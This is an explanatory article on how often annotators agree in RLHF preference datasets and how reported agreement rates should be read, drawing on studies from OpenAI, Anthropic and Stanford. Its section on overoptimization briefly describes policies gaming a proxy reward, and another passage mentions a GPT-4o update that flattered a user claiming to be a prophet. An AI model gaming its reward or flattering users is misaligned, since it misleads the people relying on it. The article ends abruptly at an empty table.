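# How often human annotators agree in preference datasets, and how much label noise that implies

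## Preference labels, reward models and why label noise matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written formula for success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning an objective from comparisons between behaviours. RLHF is now a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant. Usually, a person, called an annotator, reads a prompt with two responses, called a preference pair, and picks the better response. The recorded choice is called a label.

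Two annotators who judge the same pair of responses often choose differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement at 60 to 75 percent. The majority preference for a pair is the response that most of the annotator pool would pick, and labels that go against it are label noise. Some of these labels are mistakes and others reflect differences of taste, but in the training data they look like every other label. The harm they do depends on how the labels are used after they are collected.

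### From the annotator's screen to a score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the screen that the AI company Anthropic gave its crowdworkers. The worker types a message asking the model for help with a task, then chooses the more helpful and honest of two responses, and the conversation continues. A typical conversation yields about four preference pairs. The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition. The screen also asked how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest rating and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so the resulting labels don't distinguish "slightly better" from "far better".

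OpenAI had each annotator rank between four and nine responses to a prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one person ranking nine responses produces 36 labels, which are not independent of each other. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they had to keep the comparisons from each prompt together as one training example.

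A reward model learns from such pairs to give each response a score. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number, the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate reward model is practical because researchers can train it with ordinary supervised learning, test it by itself, and then use it to score any number of responses that no human has read.

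### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators supply choices and the reward model outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

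Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, σ is the logistic function, and the difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap. The probabilities depend only on this gap, so adding ten points to every response's reward does not change them.

With a gap of 1 in favour of A, an annotator picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. A gap of 3 gives 95 percent, and a gap of zero gives 50 percent. So the model implies that people will disagree on close pairs even when nobody is careless or misreads the instructions. At a gap of 1, 27 labels in 100 go against the majority preference, and two independent annotators pick the same response only 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

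Disagreement between annotators is even useful, because the minority labels let a reward model learn how much better one response is than another. Training minimizes the average loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), over all pairs. If the model scores response A 1 point above response B, the loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators chose A. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, where the predicted share choosing A matches the observed share. If all 100 had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so the labels would not determine how large the gap should be.

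Bai and colleagues tested whether the formula describes real annotators by sorting held-out pairs by the gap in score and counting how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results followed the logistic curve closely. With harmlessness data mixed in, the model was slightly under-confident. This is decent evidence for the formula, but only for responses like those in the training data; the same researchers found serious failures once training pushed scores much higher.

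### Optimizing against the score

The last step uses the reward model to improve the responses of the policy, the language model that writes them. In reinforcement learning, one common method, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The other common method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

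Both methods raise the score, and up to a point they raise quality too. Past that point, the score still rises but true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning reward, but the reward doesn't exactly match the intended goal. His examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well.

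Measuring this with people would be very expensive, because they would have to assess the true quality of the policy's output repeatedly during optimization, with enough labels each time to detect small differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which costs almost nothing to compute.

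The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling they could fit it with a simple curve. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy; then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient α is the early rate of improvement and β is the rate at which the gains erode. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and larger training sets both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

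*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still takes this approach, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of up to 4 billion.

### How label noise enters

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the gap, so the labels contained no noise. Optimizing against the proxy reward models trained on these labels still led to overoptimization, so label noise cannot be the only cause. But there is good reason to expect noise to make overoptimization worse. A proxy trained on noisy labels estimates the true reward less accurately, overrating some responses and underrating others. Optimizing for high proxy scores then favors the overrated responses along with the good ones.

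Gao and colleagues work out the simplest version of this. Let the proxy score be the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the random error in the scores has a third of the variance of the reward, three quarters of the apparent improvement is real. In this toy case, the true reward keeps growing with more optimization, though more slowly than the score. The measured fall in true reward must therefore come from errors with a different distribution or from some other mechanism.

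Coste and colleagues came closer to a direct test by running the gold-and-proxy experiment both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. In best-of-n sampling, averaging the scores prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean but not when a quarter were reversed. Preventing it then required a more cautious rule, such as using the lowest of the five scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, the proxies disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. Their disagreement probably understates the damage, since all five learned from the same reversed labels and any error they share does not show up as disagreement.

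How much harm label noise does in general depends on whether it averages out. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that reward models memorize wrong labels and that policy optimization then amplifies the errors. If a label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected training loss is (1−ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one, so lowering the total means partly fitting the wrong labels. This is correct, but with a binary choice and ρ below one half, the expected loss is still lowest when the model favors the right response, only by a smaller margin. Memorization does harm when there are too few correct labels on similar pairs to outweigh the wrong one.

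Aouad and colleagues similarly prove that the best attainable gain in true reward grows with the number of comparisons at the same slow rate whether the labels are clean or follow the Bradley–Terry model; noise changes the constant factor. In their experiment, drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities reversed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, and the gain still grew as predicted, though the fit was somewhat looser. They guess that noisy labels require more data before the pattern becomes clear. By this account, label noise mostly increases the amount of data needed, and estimating that increase requires knowing how noisy the labels are.

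Collecting more labels does not correct errors that annotators share. If most annotators favour a flattering answer, more labels will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score flattery highly. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data that gives too much weight to supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour. Annotators who share a bias agree with each other, so a high agreement rate does not rule out bias.

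### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair, which isn't enough to tell whether that label is noise. If 1,000 pairs all have a reward gap of 1, about 270 of the labels will go against the majority preference, but nothing in the dataset marks which ones. If a second annotator labels the same pairs, the two annotators will disagree on about 390. These disagreements can be counted and, given some assumptions about why people differ, used to estimate how many labels go against the majority preference.

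Labeling a pair a second time uses money that could pay for labeling a new one. Bai and colleagues openly chose new pairs over second labels, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would do as well as a smaller, more intensively validated dataset. They checked agreement on about 320 examples from a dataset of some 140,000 comparisons, and they mainly compared Anthropic's own researchers with crowdworkers rather than crowdworkers with each other.

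Few preference datasets have several labels per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) draws on two that do: MultiPref, with four annotations for each pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for collections in which different groups of annotators had judged the same items and found few that could be used. PRISM, a 2024 collection of conversations, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and the release of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined contains only aggregated scores. Most of the leading companies' preference data is not public. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

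Most of what is known about label noise comes from small samples of repeated judgements, published as an agreement rate. To interpret that rate, a reader needs to know which annotators were compared, which pairs they judged, and how the study handled ties. Someone evaluating a reward model also needs to know the highest accuracy possible at that rate, because a model that matches 70 percent of held-out labels could be mediocre or close to the limit. Anyone setting up a gold-and-proxy experiment has to decide how many labels to reverse, and on which pairs.

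## How to read a reported agreement rate

Raw agreement is the number of pairs on which two annotators gave the same answer, divided by the number they both judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the probability that two different, randomly chosen people agree on a randomly chosen question. Many published figures don't follow this definition, and the same judgements can produce figures 20 or 30 percentage points apart depending on how the researchers count.

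### Who was on each side of the comparison

An agreement rate depends on whom or what an annotator is compared with. If every annotator in a pool picks the majority preference 80 percent of the time, independently on each pair, two annotators agree on 68 percent of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). An annotator and a researcher who picks the majority preference 90 percent of the time agree on 74 percent. An annotator also agrees with the majority of three others on about 74 percent, because a vote among three removes some individual errors. If the annotator's own vote is one of the three, the figure rises to 84 percent because that vote helps determine the majority.

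*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports 62.7 percent agreement. Four crowdworkers judged each of 500 pairs, and the researchers compared the fourth worker's answer with the majority of the first three. Workers could also answer "equal", and the researchers gave half a point when only one side had chosen it. Under that rule, people choosing at random among the three answers would score 56 percent, so 62.7 percent is much closer to chance than it looks.

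### How many options there were

Raw agreement depends heavily on the number of possible answers, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two people who pick at random agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Suppose two annotators pick the same response on 70 percent of pairs, and on 60 percent of those they also agree whether it is "slightly" or "much" better. Their agreement is 70 percent on a two-option question but 42 percent on the four-option version, even though their judgement of which response is better hasn't changed.

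Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here a is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each annotator used each answer. With two options, each chosen half the time, p_e is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2a − 1. An agreement rate of 72.6 percent then gives a kappa of 2 × 0.726 − 1, or about 0.45.

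The shortcut fails when one answer is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio cite a case in which 95 percent of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5 percent, so annotators who agree on 90 percent of items do slightly worse than chance. In preference data, whether one answer is much more common depends on how the researchers record the answers. Suppose two annotators compare a new model's responses with an old model's. Each chooses the new model's response 80 percent of the time, and they agree on 72.6 percent of pairs. If the researchers record the answers as "new" or "old", chance agreement is 68 percent and kappa is only 0.14. If they record the same choices as "left" or "right", with the positions shuffled, kappa is 0.45. The lower kappa leaves out the agreement that comes from both annotators generally liking the new model. Anyone training a reward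 model wants to keep that agreement, so the left-or-right figure is usually the relevant one.

Many papers also describe their kappa value with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that the thresholds for these words are not universally accepted.

### What happened to ties and weak preferences

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and may answer "equal". They pick the same response on 50 pairs and opposite responses on 15. On 5 pairs both answer "equal", and on the other 30 only one of them does. Researchers could report any of these figures:

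| Treatment of "equal" | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count it as a third answer | 55% |
| No such option, so annotators guess instead | about 68% |
| Give half a point when only one annotator chooses it | 70% |
| Drop every pair on which either annotator chose it | 77% |
| Count it as compatible with any answer | 85% |

Dropping weak preferences raises the agreement rate further. Suppose at least one annotator chose only "slightly better" on 20 of the 65 decided pairs, and the annotators agreed on 11 of those 20. Removing these pairs leaves 39 agreements on 45 pairs, or 87 percent.

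Zheng and colleagues had six models answer MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had the answers judged mostly by graduate students. On the first turn, human judges agreed 63 percent of the time with ties included and 81 percent without them. Correcting for chance agreement (33 percent with ties, 50 percent without) gives about 0.45 and 0.62, so a gap remains. Excluding ties reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479, so the higher rate describes only the two thirds of cases in which people had a clear preference.

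The excluded share can be just as large elsewhere. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7 percent of votes were ties and another 17.0 percent were "both are bad". Lee (2026) finds in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that ties concentrate in comparisons between closely matched models, and describes an analysis without them as a best case.

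### Which pairs the annotators judged

Annotators disagree more when two responses are close in quality, so a dataset's agreement rate depends on where its responses came from. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators agree 61 percent of the time at a reward gap of 1 and 91 percent at a gap of 3. If two samples from one model typically differ by 1 point, and responses from a strong and a weak model by 3, the same annotators will look much less reliable on a dataset of the first kind than on one of the second.

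Automated judges agree with people more often when the gap between the options is larger. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and human voters rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent as the difference in win rate between the two models increased. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge agreed with people about half the time when its scores for two results differed by less than two points, and 87 percent of the time when they differed by more than ten.

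Ties make agreement rates harder to interpret. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena voters call a tie in 44 percent of votes between two versions of one model, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. But when voters choose between two versions, they favour one side more strongly than the models' overall ratings predict. Dropping ties from a dataset of similar responses may therefore leave mostly pairs with an obvious difference, and the agreement rate would not reflect how hard the original task was.

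### How the researchers chose the annotators

Many projects test applicants and hire the ones whose answers match the researchers' own. This removes careless people, but it also removes careful people with different tastes. Suppose that 40 percent of pairs contain a long answer and a concise one, and that half the applicants always prefer the long one and half always prefer the concise one. On the remaining pairs, any two applicants agree 70 percent of the time. Two random applicants then agree on 62 percent of all pairs. If the researchers prefer long answers and hire only applicants who do too, agreement among those hired is 82 percent, even though they are no more careful than the other applicants.

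James gives the same warning about experts with similar backgrounds, who may agree partly because they share a bias. Showing annotators a common second opinion can have a similar effect. When MT-bench judges disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning, and the judges were willing to switch in 34 percent of those cases. A reader should check whether the annotators worked alone, and whether the researchers measured agreement on the same kind of question they had used for hiring.

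### How many pairs the figure rests on

An agreement rate is a sample proportion, so its 95 percent interval is approximately

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of pairs that both annotators judged. A rate of 63 percent on 320 pairs comes out at ±5.3 points, or roughly 58 to 68 percent. If another team reports 67 percent on 320 pairs of its own, the two results are compatible with identical annotators, since the difference would have to exceed about 7 points to stand out from sampling error. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 2,240 pairs. For balanced binary labels the interval on kappa is twice as wide, so the 63 percent becomes a kappa of 0.26 ± 0.11.

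Lee's rule of thumb is that detecting a preference for one of two models takes about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is how far the win rate is from one half. The same arithmetic applies to agreement on a two-option question. If the true agreement rate is 56 percent, a study needs about 730 pairs for a 90 percent chance of showing that its annotators agree more often than they would by guessing.

These formulas assume independent pairs. When the pairs come from rankings, the real interval is wider, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs. n counts only the pairs that more than one person judged, so it can be much smaller than the dataset. *ReFigBench* has 2,990 human judgements with a clear preference, but only 154 of its pairs have judgements from more than one person. A 70 percent agreement rate on 154 pairs would have an interval of ±7 points.

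### Graded scales: weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

When annotators answer on a scale, say from "A much better" to "B much better", ordinary kappa treats a one-step difference as no better than a complete reversal. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, writes the usual weights as one formula. Two answers that lie d steps apart on a scale of C points earn the credit

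$$w = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{C-1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

A one-step difference on a five-point scale gets a credit of 0.75 with linear weights (γ = 1) and 0.94 with quadratic weights (γ = 2). Weighted kappa compares the average credit with the credit expected by chance, just as ordinary kappa compares observed agreement with chance agreement.

The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated the same exercises from 1 to 5. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A reader who sees only "kappa = 0.74" can't tell which kind of weights was used.

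Even when the weights are known, the rate at which annotators picked the same response can't be calculated from weighted kappa alone. For example, suppose two studies use a four-point scale with no middle option, and in both, annotators use each answer a quarter of the time and differ by one step on 40 percent of pairs. In the first study, every difference is between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", so the annotators pick the same response on 60 percent of pairs. In the second, every difference is between "slightly better" and "much better" for the same response, so they pick the same response every time. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.84 in both. Solving κ = 2a − 1 for a would give an agreement rate of 92 percent, which is wrong for both studies.

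Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers use alpha because it handles any number of annotators and doesn't require all of them to judge every item. They can count every mismatch as 1 or give larger differences more weight. With a large sample of balanced binary labels, alpha is also about 2a − 1. On a graded scale it has the same problem as weighted kappa, so the most useful reports give both the raw and corrected figures, each with an interval, as *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends for ordinal scales.

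### Rating each response or choosing between two

Annotators can choose between two responses directly, or rate each one separately so that researchers can infer the preference from the scores. Bansal and colleagues compared the two formats on 500 pairs. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated the responses separately from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between them directly. For each pair, the researchers combined several workers' answers into one label per format. The two labels differed on 59.4 percent of pairs.

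That figure sounds worse than it is, because the formats favoured opposite responses on only 14.2 percent of pairs. On the other mismatched pairs, one format gave "equal" and the other a preference. If those cases count as half an agreement, as in the researchers' own measure, agreement between the formats is 63 percent, almost the same as the 62.7 percent they found between workers using the same format. The comparison isn't quite fair, because combined labels should agree more than single ones. Still, different people answered in each format, so much of the mismatch could be ordinary disagreement between people.

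Separate evidence indicates that the format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5 labels, using either direct choices between responses or separate ratings of each response. They then used the models for best-of-64 sampling and had people evaluate the results. When evaluators chose between responses directly, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When evaluators rated responses separately, the gains were about 4 points for choices and 5 for ratings, too close to distinguish.

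*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) removed the main weakness of that design by giving both formats to the same people. The study used 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and 33 annotators recruited from a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each pair in both formats, rating each response from 1 to 5 and choosing A, B or neither, at different times and in a different order.

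| Agreement between two annotators | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, with "neither" as a third answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one "neither" | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct choice gives higher agreement than separate ratings on the strict measure but lower agreement on the lenient one, because separate ratings are often equal. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that direct choices are more reliable, and the nearly equal kappas support that conclusion. Converting the kappa of 0.40 with κ = 2a − 1 would give 70 percent agreement, which matches neither measure.

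The study's more surprising result is that annotators often contradicted themselves. When the same person judged the same pair in both formats, the two answers matched 60 percent of the time, hardly more than the 59 percent for two different people making direct choices. Some of this must be ordinary inconsistency over time, which the study can't separate from the effect of the format because nobody answered in the same format twice. The two formats also had little overlap in which pairs drew serious disagreement (0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete). But with two annotators per pair, a single odd answer can make a pair look disputed, so the low overlap is only weak evidence that disagreement doesn't depend on the pair.

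Dsouza and Kovatchev also removed the 13 percent of pairs on which direct choices conflicted most, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. They take this as a sign that the remaining data is high quality. But removing the largest disagreements raises agreement whatever caused them, so a rate calculated after such a filter is weak evidence of how reliable the annotators were.

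## Agreement in five early studies

Most claims about how often annotators agree go back to five projects published between 2019 and 2023, three at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at Stanford University. Their main figures range from 38 to 77 percent. Much of that spread is unrelated to how carefully the annotators judged, because the projects differed in the questions they asked and how they chose annotators.

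### Picking the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices. The model either continued a passage of fiction in a given style, such as a cheerful one, or summarized news articles or Reddit posts. Freelancers working through the data-labeling company Scale AI saw four candidate texts and picked the best. Showing four at once saved money because an annotator had to read the original passage only once.

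Five different annotators answered 5 percent of the questions, and two of the authors later answered a sample of 100 of these. For cheerful continuations, the two authors picked the same text 62 percent of the time, two annotators 38 percent, and an annotator and an author 44 percent. For Reddit summaries, the figures were 61, 46 and 38 percent. Chance agreement is 25 percent.

Those figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors and annotators, but the appendix gives them as the rates at which annotators agreed with each other. The appendix lists all the comparisons side by side, each with an error margin, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

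The mix-up matters most for the summaries. If the appendix is right, annotators agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which could mean they shared a standard that the authors didn't. Their strong preference for summaries copied from the post over summaries written by people also suggests a shared standard, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do. Still, the 8-point gap in agreement has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

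The authors' 61 percent is the rate at which two annotators choose the same response out of four, so it is not comparable to pairwise rates, and converting it to one requires further assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model extends to four options if the chance that an annotator picks a response is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. Suppose annotators pick one response 77 percent of the time and split their remaining picks equally among the other three. Two annotators then make the same choice 61 percent of the time, and they would agree on 67 percent of random pairs drawn from the same four responses. If the four rewards are instead evenly spaced, with a gap that gives the same 61 percent, the annotators would agree on 80 percent of random pairs.

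### Reddit summaries, two at a time

A year later, an OpenAI team with some of the same members returned to the Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team wanted to avoid the earlier mismatch between what the researchers meant by quality and what the annotators rewarded. They gave new annotators paid training on a shared set of pairs, often telling them straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, discussed difficult pairs with them in a chat room, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on.

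Without having seen the post, an annotator first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. The annotator then gave a preference between the summaries on a nine-point scale. The researchers calculated agreement only from which summary each annotator preferred, and excluded pairs on which either was indifferent.

Annotators agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs (±2), and researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent (±4). The margins are one standard error, so the 4-point difference is within sampling error. Both figures cover only pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries, because the researchers had judged those most often. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time (±3) and with each other 72 percent of the time.

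Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were compared. Two researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries were high-randomness samples from one model trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80 percent of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from the person who had written the post. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from 65 percent for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest, so that range reflects both annotator proficiency and pair difficulty.

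Researchers reached about 95 percent agreement on cases they had discussed with each other. That figure isn't comparable with the other agreement rates because the two judgements were no longer independent. In a discussion, one person may point out a mistake or simply persuade the other.

Since both projects used Reddit posts, their results allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Correcting for chance puts the four-way and two-way rates on a similar scale:

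- Between two researchers, kappa was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020.
- Between an annotator and a researcher, it rose from 0.17 to 0.54.
- Between two annotators, it rose from 0.28 to 0.44.

So the researchers were no more consistent than before, but the annotators agreed with them much more often. The comparison is loose because the 2020 summaries came from better models and the later figures leave out ties, but neither change explains why only the agreement rates involving annotators rose.

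High agreement was also easier to reach on this task than on most. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and the summaries had to be under 48 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to disagree about length. Agreement with the researchers was not a reliable guide to whose labels were useful either, since the reward model did not improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed with them least.

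### InstructGPT's screened and unscreened annotators

For InstructGPT, annotators judged responses to a much wider range of requests, from brainstorming to rewriting text. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork after a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. They also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings, but did not treat this as a strict cutoff. They also hired a second, unscreened group from the same companies and used none of its work for training.

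The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5, 95 percent interval) and the unscreened ones 77.3 percent (±1.3), a difference of 4.7 ± 2.0 points. Even if the overlap between pairs from the same ranking doubled the margin to ±4.0, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The unscreened group agreed 4.7 points more often than the screened group, even though the screening test rewarded agreement. The most likely reason is that the two groups judged different pairs. Most of the training comparisons were between responses from supervised models of similar quality, while the final evaluations also included much weaker models. In those evaluations, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, 85 percent of the time. If each group's rate comes from its usual work, the unscreened group had easier pairs. Easier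 pairs raised agreement between the summarization researchers by 15 points, so a modest difference in the mix of pairs would be enough to produce the 4.7-point gap.

The researchers also instructed annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They kept revising the instructions during the project, so people who had worked under several versions had more room to disagree than people who knew only the last one.

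Ties could also have contributed. The ranking screen encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, and the researchers dropped ties when training the reward model. If they also dropped ties when measuring agreement, they would have excluded more of the difficult pairs from the group that used ties more often.

Another possibility is that screening itself lowered agreement. The researchers wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content across many groups, and a team chosen for breadth may disagree more. But sensitive prompts alone can't explain the gap, because they made up only about 7 percent of the reward model's training prompts. Even if the screened group had agreed on half of those and the unscreened group on all of them, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points. A broader team might also disagree about other things, though. Measuring the effect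 of screening would require both groups to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

### Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers

Anthropic selected annotators for its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data by the quality of their writing and did not filter anyone by agreement. About 20 workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk had produced some 80 percent of the early data. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write interesting conversations also judge responses well. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way.

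The researchers later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers' and found that the two groups agreed on about 63 percent of roughly 320 pairs. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. Agreement was this low even though the dataset leaves out the crowdworkers' weakest preferences, which normally raises agreement.

An unlucky sample may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's reward model was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set, which suggests that they were harder than average or had noisier labels. Crowdworkers were also judging responses in the middle of their own conversations and knew what they had wanted from them, while researchers were reading someone else's. Although the instructions told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Crowdworkers often preferred responses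 with web links that didn't work, which a researcher who tried the links would mark down.

The harmlessness data, nearly a third of the comparisons, came from a different task in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful response. Two people can easily agree that both responses are bad but disagree about which is worse.

Crowdworkers may agree with each other well above or below the 63 percent rate at which they agree with researchers, though many readers treat the two rates as the same. Suppose both groups tend to prefer the same response in each pair, and researchers pick it 90 percent of the time. Crowdworkers must then pick it about 66 percent of the time to produce the 63 percent, and two crowdworkers would agree on only 55 percent of pairs. If crowdworkers instead share a standard that the researchers reject, they may agree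 with each other far more than 63 percent of the time. In the 2019 data, annotators agreed with each other less often than with the authors on cheerful continuations, but more often on summaries.

### One annotator against three in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system that uses language models to imitate human annotators, and collected human labels to check it against. They used a single model to generate two responses to each of 10,000 instructions and hired Mechanical Turk workers to compare each pair. *Diverging Preferences* notes that the instructions were synthetic, whereas later collections drew mainly on requests from real users.

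Applicants took a test of 25 pairs, which the five student authors drew from a larger set they had judged, keeping only pairs on which most of them agreed. Of 34 applicants, they hired the 16 whose answers matched theirs more than 70 percent of the time. They later dropped one whose answers matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That would leave 15 workers, but the paper's limitations section mentions 13.

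With only 25 questions, the test was an imprecise measure of how well someone agreed with the authors. Someone who would match them on 65 percent of such questions in the long run has a 31 percent chance of getting at least the required 18 right, and someone who would match them on 80 percent has an 11 percent chance of failing. The test pairs were also clearer than those in the real task, because the authors had excluded pairs they disagreed about among themselves.

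Dubois and colleagues let workers call either response "better" or "slightly better" but didn't let them declare a tie. The guidelines asked workers to use "slightly better" as little as possible, and they used it about 18 percent of the time. The researchers then counted "slightly better" the same as "better". Close pairs therefore stayed in the data, including some that differed only in punctuation.

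One study reports 66 percent agreement between one annotator and the majority vote of three others. If every pair of responses is equally hard to judge, two annotators would agree about 62 percent of the time. This is lower because the majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. At the other extreme, annotators are unanimous on some pairs and equally likely to choose either response on the rest. The vote then cancels no mistakes, so two annotators would also agree 66 percent of the time. If annotators differ only by chance, the true rate of agreement between two of them is between about 62 and 66 percent.

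*HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, later made the same kind of measurement, collecting four human judgements per item and comparing each annotator with the others. The average agreement was nearly the same, at 67.0 percent, and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 task categories.

### Which figures are comparable

The table gives 95 percent intervals where the sources provide a margin. The 2019 and 2020 margins are standard errors, so the intervals here are twice as wide as the published ones.

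| Study | Who was compared | Number of options | Selection of annotators | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
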